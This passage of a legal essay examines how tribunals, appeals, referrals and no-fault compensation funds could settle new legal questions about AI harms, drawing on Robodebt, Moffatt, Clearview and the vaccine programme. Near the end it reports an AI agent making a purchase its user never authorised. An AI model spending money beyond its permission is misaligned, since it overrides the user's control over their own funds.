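A class action followed, covering about 648,000 people according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia explained its approval of the $112 million settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and in June 2026 it approved a further $475 million.

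Robodebt is strong evidence that persuasive decisions can fail to protect people who were not parties, but it is weaker evidence that binding decisions would have protected them. In *Amato*, the government conceded before the judge could rule on averaging after a contested hearing. It had good reason to concede, because a judgment against it would have been public and would have bound the department in later cases. Robodebt therefore does not show how much of the harm came from the tribunal rulings' lack of binding force and how much came from their secrecy.

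### From a fixed formula to a trained model

Robodebt was a rule-based automated system, not a trained model. Carney describes it as little more than full automation of the data-matching that officials already did. People wrote the formula, and anyone with the figures could repeat the calculation and get the same result.

A ruling on averaging was easier to apply to other cases than a ruling on a chatbot would be. If averaging could not prove that Carney's applicant owed a debt, it could not prove that the student owed one either. But a finding that an airline's chatbot carelessly misstated a refund policy might not cover last month's version of the chatbot, or a customer who worded the question differently and got another answer.

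The Australian department saw every challenge and could choose which to fight, while each recipient knew only about their own. A company that deploys a chatbot has the same advantage. It may also settle strong claims confidentially, leaving tribunal members to decide mostly weak ones. But the head of the department had a statutory duty to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and a private company normally has no such duty.

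A decision that binds only the parties also leaves out people who never complain. Carney estimates that about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal, though the 545 rulings that Kyrou reports would make it nearer one in 1,500. Recipients had to go through an internal review first, and many could not get the department to make the formal decision required for an appeal.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 customers the same wrong answer, and each loses $650, about what Jake Moffatt won. The total loss is $6.5 million. If one customer in 2,000 brings a claim, the tribunal hears five cases. The airline pays $1,950 in damages if three succeed and $3,250 if all five do. Either amount gives it almost no financial reason to fix the chatbot. The actual claim rate might be higher, since an airline customer does not have to go through a benefits department's internal review. But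 the example shows why a tribunal's effect on an AI company depends mostly on people who never appear before it. A ruling protects them only if it leads the company to change its chatbot or pay without a hearing, or leads more customers to claim.

### Different results on identical facts

Inconsistency can be surprisingly common even when members mostly agree. Suppose that each panel, deciding independently, has a 0.6 probability of finding a company liable on a given set of facts. Two claimants with identical cases get different results if the first wins and the second loses, or the reverse:

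0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

So two claimants before different panels get different results 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each panel tossed a coin. The problem grows with the number of claimants, and one fault in a popular model may harm many users.

| Chance that each panel finds liability | Two identical claimants get different results | Ten identical claimants all get the same result |
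|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 35% |

Even if nine panels in ten would find the company liable, ten identical claimants have only about a one-in-three chance of all being treated alike. Before AI, a travel agency clerk who misread a refund policy might have misled a few customers before somebody noticed. A chatbot can repeat the mistake to thousands of people in a week. They may bring their claims in different provinces or countries, where no single tribunal could bind all the others even if its decisions set precedent.

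The calculation assumes identical facts, which real cases seldom have. Members rejected averaging in about 79% of the 545 Robodebt decisions, so two of them chosen at random would have about a 33% chance of disagreeing. Some of that disagreement was probably justified. Averaging could be legitimate where other evidence showed that a recipient had earned a steady income, and some of the 114 decisions that did not reject it may have concerned such people. Similarly, two people harmed by the same companion chatbot may deserve different results if one was a child and the other an adult who had read a specific warning.

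American asylum cases provide better evidence. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decision-makers within the same office or court. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The cases differed, but it is hard to believe that one judge happened to receive so many more deserving applicants.

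The asylum judges already had to follow the same appellate precedents. Binding precedent can settle what a legal test means, but each judge must still decide whether to believe a witness and how to apply the test to the facts. Asylum cases depend heavily on such judgments, and many AI cases would too. Even if a binding ruling required companies to test their chatbots, two tribunal members could still disagree about whether fifty test questions were enough.

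### Publishing decisions and following them

If the tribunal's Robodebt rulings had been published, recipients could have cited Carney's ruling in their own hearings, and members who had accepted averaging could have read why others had not. A legal aid office that saw fifty rulings against the same method might have looked for a test case years before *Amato*. The department could still have said that members disagreed, but journalists could have counted the rulings on each side. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions or implications for policy, and Australia has since written a similar requirement into law.

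The tribunal published its decision in *Moffatt*, so people other than Air Canada and Moffatt could learn from it. The decision bound no other business, but lawyers in several countries have discussed it. A company with a customer-service chatbot can read why Air Canada lost and check its own chatbot's answers against its refund policy.

Publication reduces inconsistency only if members take earlier decisions seriously. If the second panel in the calculation follows the first panel's published ruling half the time and otherwise decides independently, the chance of different results falls from 48% to 24%. If it follows the ruling four times in five, the chance is just under 10%. Neither panel needs the power to bind the other. *Vavilov*'s requirement that a tribunal justify departing from an established line of decisions is one way to encourage members to take earlier rulings seriously.

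A more recent Australian case gives some support to relying on persuasive decisions. In 2024 a senior panel of the same tribunal found that officials had apparently allocated someone's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights. According to Carney, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. But this was only a year after the Royal Commission's report, and the department was unlikely to risk a second scandal. An AI company that has never faced such an inquiry might be less cooperative.

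### The case for leaving the next member free

There is also good reason not to let a tribunal's first ruling on a new question bind everyone, because the first case may be a bad one to make law from. In *Moffatt*, neither side had a lawyer, Air Canada offered little evidence, and the decision leaves it unclear whether careful testing would have been a defence. If that decision had bound every later tribunal member in British Columbia, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have lost because Air Canada argued its case poorly. Carney's ruling on averaging turned out to be right, but he too had to decide without proper argument from one side.

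A company might also exploit a tribunal whose first ruling bound everyone. It could settle with claimants who had lawyers and good evidence, then fight someone who had neither and use the resulting precedent against later claimants. Companies can also do this when earlier decisions are only persuasive, but a later tribunal member can still accept an obvious argument that the earlier claimant missed.

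Making the first ruling binding on everyone would not, in itself, make tribunals more accurate. Suppose the company is liable under existing law and each panel has a 60% chance of recognising this. If the first ruling binds everyone, a hundred identical claimants have a 60% chance of all winning and a 40% chance of all losing. If each ruling binds only its parties, about sixty win and forty lose. The expected number of correct results is sixty in both cases, but only the binding ruling ensures that all the claimants are treated equally. If tribunal rulings had bound everyone in Robodebt, one might have stopped the scheme in 2017, or one of the 114 rulings in the department's favour might have become the law for everybody until a court overturned it.

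Waiting for several rulings can improve accuracy. If each panel has a 60% chance of being right and eleven panels decide the question independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. A tribunal could then treat the majority's view as an established line. But on average four or five of those eleven claimants would get the wrong result in the meantime. The improvement also requires that panels decide independently and are right more often than not. If each panel copies the last, the majority is little more likely to be right than a single panel.

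Defenders of binding precedent can reply that a later tribunal member can distinguish an earlier case and a higher body can overrule it. This works well when the losing party can afford to appeal, but a customer with $650 at stake seldom can. A mistaken ruling in a small claim might therefore bind people for years because nobody found it worth correcting.

The case for flexibility is also stronger for some questions than for others. How thoroughly a company should test a chatbot changes as testing improves, and a standard written for the chatbots of 2024 might already be too lenient for today's agents. Members learn from each new case, so it is reasonable to accept some inconsistency for a while. By contrast, whether "representative" in Reyes's tenancy statute includes an AI agent depends mainly on the statute's words and purpose, and landlords and tenants both need to know the answer.

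The legality of averaging was a question of that second kind. The formula was the same for every recipient, so a few carefully argued cases could have exposed the flaw as well as 431 did. The tribunal learned little from leaving the question open after March 2017, while the department went on demanding money that people did not owe.

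## How a tribunal can get a new legal question settled

A tribunal limited by (1a) cannot settle a legal question for people outside the case, but it can often help the question reach a body that can. The four main procedures for doing this affect the person who brought the claim very differently.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What happens to the claimant meanwhile | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|---|
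| Declining the case | The tribunal, sometimes at the respondent's request | Has to start again in court | Nobody, unless a court later rules |
| Appeal | The losing party | Has a decision, but may wait for the money | The parties and lower tribunals |
| Internal panel | The tribunal's president or a party | Waits for the panel | The parties; other members must consider it |
| Question sent to a higher court | Usually the tribunal | Waits while the tribunal pauses the case | The tribunal and, as precedent, later cases |

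### Declining the case

The US Copyright Claims Board has three officers who decide small copyright disputes as an alternative to federal court. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Report* (2026), Congress created the Board in December 2020, and the Board can award up to $30,000. Respondents have 60 days to opt out. Those who stay give up their right to a jury, so the Board probably avoids the constitutional problem in *Jarkesy*.

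Suppose a photographer complains to the Board that a company's image generator produced near copies of one of her photographs. The Board's statute, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Small Claims*, requires it to dismiss a claim it finds unsuitable. A claim can be unsuitable because it lacks essential expert testimony, or because it raises an issue of law or fact that could exceed the Board's competence or create more proceedings than the Board could reasonably handle. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Claims Board Handbook* (2024), the company can ask for dismissal on these grounds, or the Board can act without a request.

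The photographer may then sue in federal court. The three-year time limit stops running while the Board has her case, so she loses some months and her filing fee but keeps her claim. She gets an answer to her legal question only if she can afford the lawsuit. If the case reaches a federal appeal court, that court's answer will bind the lower federal courts in its region.

The statute requires the Board to dismiss a claim if the Board is not competent to decide a legal issue or cannot manage the work involved. This does not support conclusion (4), that tribunals cannot decide cases for which there is no rule, because the statute does not mention novelty and provides for the Board to decide some unsettled law. When court precedents conflict and the Board cannot reconcile them, it must follow the law of the federal jurisdiction where the claimant could have sued. If she could have sued in several,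 the Board chooses the one with the most significant ties to the parties and their conduct.

For example, the appeal courts for California and New York might disagree about whether a company "copies" a photograph when a customer's prompt produces the copy. If the photographer could have sued only in New York, the Board would apply the New York court's view, even if it preferred the California court's reasoning. The Board would not be making new law, but a photographer whose case belonged in California might get a different result on the same facts. If no court has ruled on the question, the Board would have to interpret the copyright statute itself or dismiss the claim.

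The Board may also consult the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, on general issues of law, but not on the facts of a pending case or how the law applies to them.

The Board publishes its final determinations, but nobody may cite them as legal precedent, even before the Board itself, so they have less authority than an ordinary persuasive decision. A photographer could not rely on another photographer's earlier win on the same complaint. The ban may encourage companies not to opt out, because losing one small case cannot give later claimants a precedent. It also removes the simplest way to make results more consistent, which is for members to follow each other's published reasoning.

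A court ordinarily cannot correct the Board's legal mistakes either. A federal court may set aside a determination only if there was fraud or misconduct, the Board exceeded its authority or failed to decide the matter, or a party had a good excuse for defaulting. A new question therefore hardly ever reaches the courts once the Board answers it, though it can if the Board declines it or the company opts out.

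British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has more choice about which claims to hear. According to one of its decisions, it must refuse a claim outside its jurisdiction and may refuse one that another legally binding process would resolve more appropriately. A 2018 British Columbia bill also lets it refuse a claim if the issues are "too complex" for its process or otherwise impractical for it to manage.

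A claim can be legally new without being complex. Apparently no tribunal had decided the question in *Moffatt* before, but the main evidence was a chatbot's reply and a web page that contradicted it. The case of the household robot that injured an infant would be far more complex, even under well-established negligence rules, because the tribunal would need experts to explain years of testing.

One objection to letting a tribunal decline cases is that it may turn away the people it was created to serve. A judgment reproduced by Canadian Lawyer describes the Civil Resolution Tribunal's general purpose as quick, efficient and inexpensive dispute resolution. A company could defeat that purpose by submitting 300 pages about its model and then arguing that the case is too complex for the tribunal.

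Feng reports in *Wallace Feng discusses recent statistics from the U.S. Copyright Claims Board* that claimants had filed 1,920 claims with the Copyright Claims Board since June 2022. Only 47, about 2.4%, had reached a final determination, and most had been dismissed. These figures don't show how many claims the Board found unsuitable. According to IPWatchdog, the Board estimated that it spent as much as three-quarters of its time checking claims and explaining their deficiencies, which suggests that badly prepared claims are a much bigger problem than difficult law.

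A tribunal could reduce the danger by refusing a claim only when it cannot fairly establish the facts, not merely because the law is unsettled.

### How the Clearview appeals defined monitoring

An appeal keeps the case within the system and can produce a binding answer. The best recent example involving AI is the dispute between the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

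Clearview's software constantly searches the public internet for photographs of faces. An algorithm converts each face into a set of numbers, called a vector, and stores similar faces close together. A client, such as a foreign police force, uploads a photograph and receives the closest matches, with links to their sources. The database contains tens of billions of images.

In May 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, arguing among other things that UK data protection law did not apply to it. The law covers a company outside the UK if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The legal question was whether automated face matching counts as monitoring and, if so, who is doing the monitoring.

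The First-tier Tribunal heard that question in November 2022 and answered it in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). It found that Clearview did not monitor people itself, but that its clients did and its work was closely related to their monitoring. It still held that the Commissioner had no power over Clearview, because the clients' activities on behalf of foreign states fell outside the legislation.

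The Commissioner appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the result in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview's barrister had argued that monitoring means watching, scrutinising or learning about someone, and that nobody at Clearview could see the data. The three judges rejected the comparison with a human watcher. They agreed with the Commissioner that a hotel monitors people in its lobby as soon as it starts recording them on a security camera, even if nobody ever watches the recording. The hotel is monitoring them because it has made it possible for somebody to look at the recording if necessary.

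The judges applied the same reasoning to Clearview. Before any client searched for one particular man, Clearview had collected police mugshots of him and pictures of him drinking alcohol, holding a large quantity of dollar bills, carrying a handgun, and appearing with the same child over time. Clearview objected that it sorted its data by face, not by behaviour. The judges replied that anyone who wants to monitor a person's behaviour would naturally organise the information by person.

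They also warned against reading the law "through the prism of analogue methods of monitoring and surveillance". In their view, monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later use it to profile people. They did not hold that collecting data is always enough. Clearview also analysed and organised its images for clients to search, so a website that only archived public photographs might not be covered.

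*Clearview* shows that a tribunal can apply an old verb to a machine without deciding whether the machine has a mind. "Monitoring" is an activity that software can perform without a person watching. The hacking statutes are harder to apply to an AI agent because "knowingly" describes a state of mind. *Clearview* was also an easier case than Dana Reyes's claim about the word "representative", because the introductory text of the legislation in *Clearview* showed that its drafters had large-scale automated data processing in mind. Nothing suggests that the drafters of her tenancy statute ever considered AI agents.

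The Upper Tribunal also held that the exclusion on which the First-tier Tribunal had relied did not cover a private company just because it served foreign states. It sent the case back for the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal on the basis that the Commissioner had the power to act. Its interpretation now binds the First-tier Tribunal in other cases, including those against other companies.

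The answer may still change, because Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview still denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

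Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner, argues in writing that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the court agrees that Clearview itself monitors people (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The court does not appear to have given judgment yet. When it does, its interpretation will bind both tribunals.

### Australia's guidance and appeals panel

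A tribunal can also give important questions to its own senior members. In October 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt cases with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a guidance and appeals panel. The tribunal's president can send the panel a case that raises an issue important to administrative decisions generally. In many kinds of cases, a party can also ask the president to refer an ordinary decision to the panel, for example because it may contain a serious mistake.

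Other members must consider the panel's guidance decisions when similar facts or issues arise, but the decisions are not binding precedent, so members need not follow them. The decisions also help lawyers advising later claimants, who know which one to read first.

On 4 February 2026, the panel ruled on the use of facial recognition by Bunnings, a hardware chain. Bunnings had scanned the face of every person who entered 63 of its stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that the system compared the faces with a database of people Bunnings considered high-risk. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports that Bunnings scanned hundreds of thousands of customers. In 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, had found that Bunnings breached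 their privacy.

The panel partly disagreed. Australian privacy law normally requires consent to collect sensitive information, but makes an exception for certain responses to unlawful activity. According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the panel found that facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* adds that Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its stores. A shop with only occasional shoplifting would have a much weaker case.

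Bunnings won only in part. According to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the panel upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment.

The ruling soon affected other businesses because the regulator, the OAIC, revised its advice to implement the panel's findings, as it announced in *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. A supermarket considering a similar system now has official guidance based on a case it took no part in. A decision without binding force can therefore change what other companies do, provided that a regulator is willing to act on it.

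It could also spread a mistake. Vladimirova warns in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the ruling may lead to widespread use of facial recognition in shops and other privately owned spaces. Dowdle, in *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*, describes the ruling as the first by an Australian tribunal on the technology under the Privacy Act, so the panel had no earlier tribunal ruling to test its reasoning against. A party can appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law, but anyone else who thinks the panel was wrong has to wait for another case.

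### Sending a question to a higher court

In a referral, the tribunal keeps the case and sends only the legal question to a body whose answer binds later cases. Lawyers in common-law countries often call this stating a case. In Reyes's dispute, the tribunal would first establish that the landlord had given its AI agent, Sam, access to the company mailbox and allowed it to write to outsiders. It would set out those facts and ask a court whether such a program is the landlord's "representative" under the tenancy statute. The court would hear both sides and answer the question. The tribunal would then apply that answer to decide whether Reyes gets her $1,200.

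Canada's Federal Courts Act allows federal tribunals to refer a question of law to the Federal Court at any stage. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can refer one to the Federal Court of Australia, on its own initiative or at a party's request. Magistrates in England use an older procedure. They decide the case first, and a party who thinks they got the law wrong can then ask them to "state a case", which puts the legal question to the High Court.

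The tribunal should establish the facts before it asks the court a legal question. If it asked only whether "an AI agent" can be a representative, the court might give an answer that fits a program with its own mailbox but makes no sense for one that only corrects a caretaker's spelling.

The European Union has the most developed system of referral. Under article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any "court or tribunal" of a member state may ask the Court of Justice what EU law means, and must normally ask if nobody can appeal its decisions. The parties can suggest a question, but the tribunal decides whether to ask it. The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the tribunal to apply it to the facts. Its interpretation binds the tribunal that asked, and courts throughout the EU treat it as authoritative.

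This could be useful for AI claims. An Irish tribunal with power over product claims might need to know whether the EU's new liability rules cover a chatbot that went on sale before they took effect but has changed every month since. If it asked the Court of Justice, claimants in Spain and Poland would benefit from the answer too. British tribunals could once have asked the court what "monitoring" means, but the United Kingdom gave up that option for cases like *Clearview* when it left the EU.

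Only some bodies that call themselves tribunals may refer a question to the Court of Justice. To decide whether a body qualifies, the Court considers whether it has a basis in law, is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides, applies rules of law and is independent. The Court weighs these factors together and does not always require both sides to appear.

A consumer tribunal might be unable to refer a question to the Court of Justice if its jurisdiction is not compulsory. In *Denuit and Cordenier* (2005), a Belgian arbitration panel for package holidays asked the Court about travellers' rights, but the Court refused to answer because the parties had been under no obligation to use arbitration. Any respondent can opt out of the Copyright Claims Board within 60 days, so a European version of it might well be refused for a similar reason.

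Independence can be just as important. In *Banco de Santander* (2020), the Court of Justice refused a question from Spain's central tax tribunal, partly because the law did not adequately protect the tribunal's members from dismissal by the government. Twenty years earlier, the Court had accepted a reference from a similar Spanish tribunal. If a government created an AI tribunal inside its technology ministry, and the minister could easily remove its members, the tribunal might be unable to refer its hardest questions.

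France has a faster procedure for its ordinary courts. A judge who meets a new and seriously difficult question of law that arises in many disputes may ask the Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, for an opinion. The court must give it within three months. The opinion isn't binding, even on the judge who asked for it, but other judges have good reason to follow it because the same court would probably hear any final appeal.

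### Delay and cost

*Clearview* shows how long an appeal can take. The Commissioner imposed the fine in May 2022, and the question of whether British law applied was still before the Court of Appeal in October 2026. No tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview broke the rules, and the Commissioner cannot collect the fine in the meantime. Part of the delay arose because the First-tier Tribunal took nearly a year to write its decision, for which it apologised.

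The Commissioner can wait for an answer, but someone who has lost $650 because of a chatbot may not bother to. References to the Court of Justice usually take well over a year too. So a tribunal should ask for a binding answer only when the question is likely to matter after the case ends, such as what "monitoring" means, rather than how to test a 2022 chatbot.

When several cases raise the same issue, rules in parts of the First-tier Tribunal allow it to choose a lead case and pause the others until that issue is decided. The decision on the common issue also binds the parties in the paused cases, unless the tribunal agrees to exclude one of them. This could work well for fifty customers who received the same wrong answer from the same chatbot. A lead-case decision binds more people than an ordinary First-tier decision, but it does not create precedent, because it binds only people who already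 have cases before the tribunal.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, lists three barristers for Clearview and three for the regulator, all from the same chambers. Privacy International brought two more. No sensible customer would pay for such a team in a dispute over an airline ticket. If Air Canada had been able to appeal against *Moffatt* and had done so, Moffatt would have had to oppose the airline's lawyers alone or let them argue unopposed.

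A regulator or charity could argue the customer's side. *Clearview* is some evidence that this can also improve the answer. The Commissioner and the company proposed different readings of the exclusion for activities outside EU law, and the Upper Tribunal rejected both in favour of Privacy International's. A customer without a lawyer would be unlikely to find a third reading that both sides' barristers had rejected or missed.

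### Companies that settle to avoid a ruling

A company may prefer to settle and leave the legal question unanswered. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*, parties before that tribunal can settle at any stage, and most other tribunals also allow settlement. The imaginary airline whose chatbot misled 10,000 customers could pay all five complainants in full for $3,250, while a binding ruling could expose it to claims of $6.5 million. Settling would save the airline money even if it had to pay each complainant ten times their loss.

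Some proceedings restrict settlements. American judges must approve the settlement of a class action, because it affects people who did not negotiate it. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeal court cancelled a settlement between Clearview and people who accused it of misusing their photographs. The court was concerned that no representative of the nationwide class had indicated agreement to a deal with such "meager" benefits. Settling an individual small claim needs no such approval, and it would be harsh to force a customer to continue a case after the airline had offered to pay in full.

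A better solution would separate the legal question from the customer's money. English criminal law already has a similar procedure. If a jury acquits a defendant after a legal ruling the prosecution believes was wrong, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to decide the point for future cases, and the acquittal stands whatever the court decides.

A legislature could give a regulator the same power over tribunal claims. If Reyes's landlord paid her $1,200 to end the dispute, the regulator could still ask a higher court whether "representative" includes an AI agent. She would keep the money, and other tenants would get an answer. The landlord might no longer have a reason to take part, so the court would need to appoint a lawyer to argue the landlord's side. The tribunal would also have to record the essential facts before the case closed, because the court would need a proper description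 of the program.

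## Proposed AI tribunals and compensation without fault

Settling a new legal question always takes time and costs money. A legislature can remove many of these questions by changing what an injured person has to prove. Under no-fault compensation, a person receives payment for a defined kind of harm without proving that anyone did wrong. The legislature still has to make new law, but it does so before the claims arrive, and whoever decides the claims mostly has to apply that law.

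### The American vaccine programme

Several proposals for AI borrow from the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986 because it feared lawsuits against vaccine makers would cause shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the awards.

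Up to eight special masters decide the petitions. They are officers of the US Court of Federal Claims, so they are more closely tied to the courts than most tribunals are, but like a tribunal, they find facts and apply one statute to them. An injured person must normally go through the programme before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000. Anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer for the same injury.

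The programme covers 16 vaccines. For each, the Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which they must begin. If a petitioner's injury fits an entry, the special master must presume that the vaccine caused it, and the petitioner wins unless the government proves that something else probably did. Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is on the Table for flu vaccines if it begins 3 to 42 days after the injection, but it is not listed for the combined vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. The petitioner in the Federal Circuit's *Winkler v. HHS* (2023) developed the syndrome after the combined vaccine and therefore had to prove that the vaccine caused it.

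The test for injuries off the Table comes from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, a 2005 decision of the same appeal court. The petitioner must offer a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for the injury, and evidence that the timing fits. Timing alone is not enough, because people fall ill after vaccinations for unrelated reasons. But the petitioner does not need scientific certainty. In *Andreu v. Sec'y. of Health & Human Servs., No. 2008-5184* (FindLaw, 2009), the Federal Circuit reversed a special master who had demanded conclusive proof from the medical literature.

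A special master who applies *Althen* decides a case for which the Table has no entry, and the decision does not add one. The next person with the same illness after the same vaccine has to prove causation again. This routine practice is evidence against premise (3), that deciding a case without a rule for it means making new law. *Althen* is itself a rule, but it is about as general as the negligence rules a tribunal could apply to a chatbot.

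### The autism test cases

Special masters' rulings do not bind other special masters. Only the Federal Circuit's decisions bind them all. An appeal often cannot resolve disagreements between special masters, because the appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but normally accept a special master's findings of fact, and whether a vaccine can cause a particular disease is largely a question of fact. Two special masters can therefore disagree about whether the same vaccine can cause the same disease, and both decisions can survive an appeal.

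The programme's largest test of consistency came when more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, a condition not listed on the Table. From 2002 the special masters handled these claims together. The families' lawyers used test cases to present two theories. The first was that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some other vaccines, and the second was that thimerosal alone caused it. Three special masters each heard one test case on each theory. All six families lost, in decisions issued in 2009 and 2010, and the Federal Circuit upheld the two decisions that reached it.

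These rulings did not bind the thousands of families still waiting. They could have continued with new evidence or a different theory, but most did not. Dismissals across the whole programme rose from 321 in the 2010 fiscal year to 2,056 in 2011 and 2,286 in 2012, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that reviews the medical records for the government. Autism claims probably account for most of the increase.

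A tribunal with 5,000 claims about one chatbot could copy this procedure even if it had no power to set precedent. Three members who separately reach the same conclusion, after hearing expert evidence from both sides, are more persuasive than one member who heard a single unrepresented claimant. But the test cases were useful because they addressed a general question about biology, whose answer was the same for every child. Test cases would be less useful for claims about a chatbot that treated each user differently and that its developer had changed several times.

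### Thirty-eight years of claims

By 1 August 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions with the programme. It had resolved 26,670 of them, and about half of those (13,310) had led to compensation. The fund had spent about $5.67 billion on awards and legal costs.

Few successful claims depended on a special master's view of the evidence. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 11,050 led to compensation. The government conceded 4,010 of these and settled 6,506 without accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury. Only 534, or just under 5%, succeeded through a contested decision. The Table is probably part of the reason, since it often lets both sides predict the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that settlements are particularly common for injuries listed on the Table.

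Removing the need to prove fault has not made the programme quick. HRSA says a decision takes two to three years on average after a petition is filed, and hard cases can take much longer. In *Townsend v. HHS*, a man who blamed a flu vaccine for his multiple sclerosis filed his petition in April 2014, and the Federal Circuit ruled in March 2026, almost twelve years later.

The programme hasn't eliminated lawyers either. In the 2025 fiscal year, it spent $206.6 million, about 31% of it on lawyers' fees and costs. It pays a petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, provided the petitioner had a reasonable basis for it and acted in good faith. This adds to the programme's costs, but it lets people who can't afford a lawyer get one.

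Claims can also be very hard to win under a no-fault scheme. COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme for emergency medical products, in which officials decide the claims instead of special masters. By June 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims with it and 90 had received money, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Claimants don't have to prove fault there either, but they must file within a year of receiving the product and provide much stronger evidence of causation. An AI scheme with the same rules would reject most of its claimants.

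### Who writes the list

The vaccine programme depends on general rules that a special master could not make. Congress created the fund and set the payment for a death at $250,000, and it must tax a new vaccine before the fund can pay for injuries from it. The Secretary decides by regulation which injuries are on the Table and how soon they must begin. Special masters decide the questions that differ from one petitioner to the next, such as when the symptoms began, whether another illness explains them, and how much to award for the pain.

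Changes to the Table can be political as well as scientific. In 2017 the Secretary added shoulder injuries caused by the way a vaccine is injected. In January 2021 the department published a rule removing them but later rescinded the rule, so the injuries are still on the Table. Some news reports have speculated that the present Secretary may try to add autism, although the families lost all six test cases. A court could review a decision to add it, but a special master would have to apply the new entry while it was in effect.

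An AI tribunal with a similar list would comply with (1a), because someone else would have made the general rules. The quality of the list would limit the quality of the tribunal's decisions.

### Compensation funds for AI

*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) adapts the vaccine programme most directly. Its scheme would cover regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products in real conditions under a regulator's supervision, with temporary exemptions from some rules. If such a product injures someone, the company may have been exempt from the rule it would otherwise have broken. The state would pay the injured person without requiring proof of negligence or a defect.

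Tran's best argument is that a state that designs and supervises the experiment helps create the risk, and so owes something to the people who are hurt. The scheme would also spare small companies, especially in poorer countries, from claims they could not afford. Tran leaves open whether it would replace or supplement lawsuits, and how governments and companies would divide the cost. The scheme would not cover an airline's chatbot or a landlord's AI agent in ordinary commercial use.

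*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recognises that extending public compensation to ordinary commercial AI is harder to justify. Vaccination also protects people who never receive the vaccine, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit, and its benefits to the public are less clear. If public money covered the harm, companies would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. The American vaccine programme mostly avoids this problem because a tax on each dose funds it. A levy on AI subscriptions could fund compensation for AI harms in the same way.

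For larger accidents, Tran considers the layered insurance that covers nuclear power. The Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly European states, makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable without proof of fault, so victims always know whom to claim against. Private insurance must provide at least €700 million, the state a further €500 million, and the member states together another €300 million.

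AI has no obvious equivalent of the plant operator. The company that deals with the victim may be a start-up that adapted another company's model and could never afford such insurance. Making the developer responsible instead would give victims a richer defendant but also make the developer pay for careless changes by companies it had never heard of. Tran adds that states would have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", which is much harder to identify than a release of radiation.

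In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) proposes starting with a smaller scheme, in which AI companies would contribute to a fund with a schedule of compensation for different kinds of harm. The fund's administrators would check only that the harm happened and that the schedule covered it. A pilot might cover unauthorised payments by AI agents above a minimum amount.

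Haykel gives the example of a Washington Post reporter whose AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. A loss that small would probably fall below the minimum. But a customer whose agent spent $3,000 in the same way would only have to prove that the agent made the payment and that they had not authorised it. Nobody would need to work out how much testing a reasonable developer would have done.

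### South Africa's withdrawn draft

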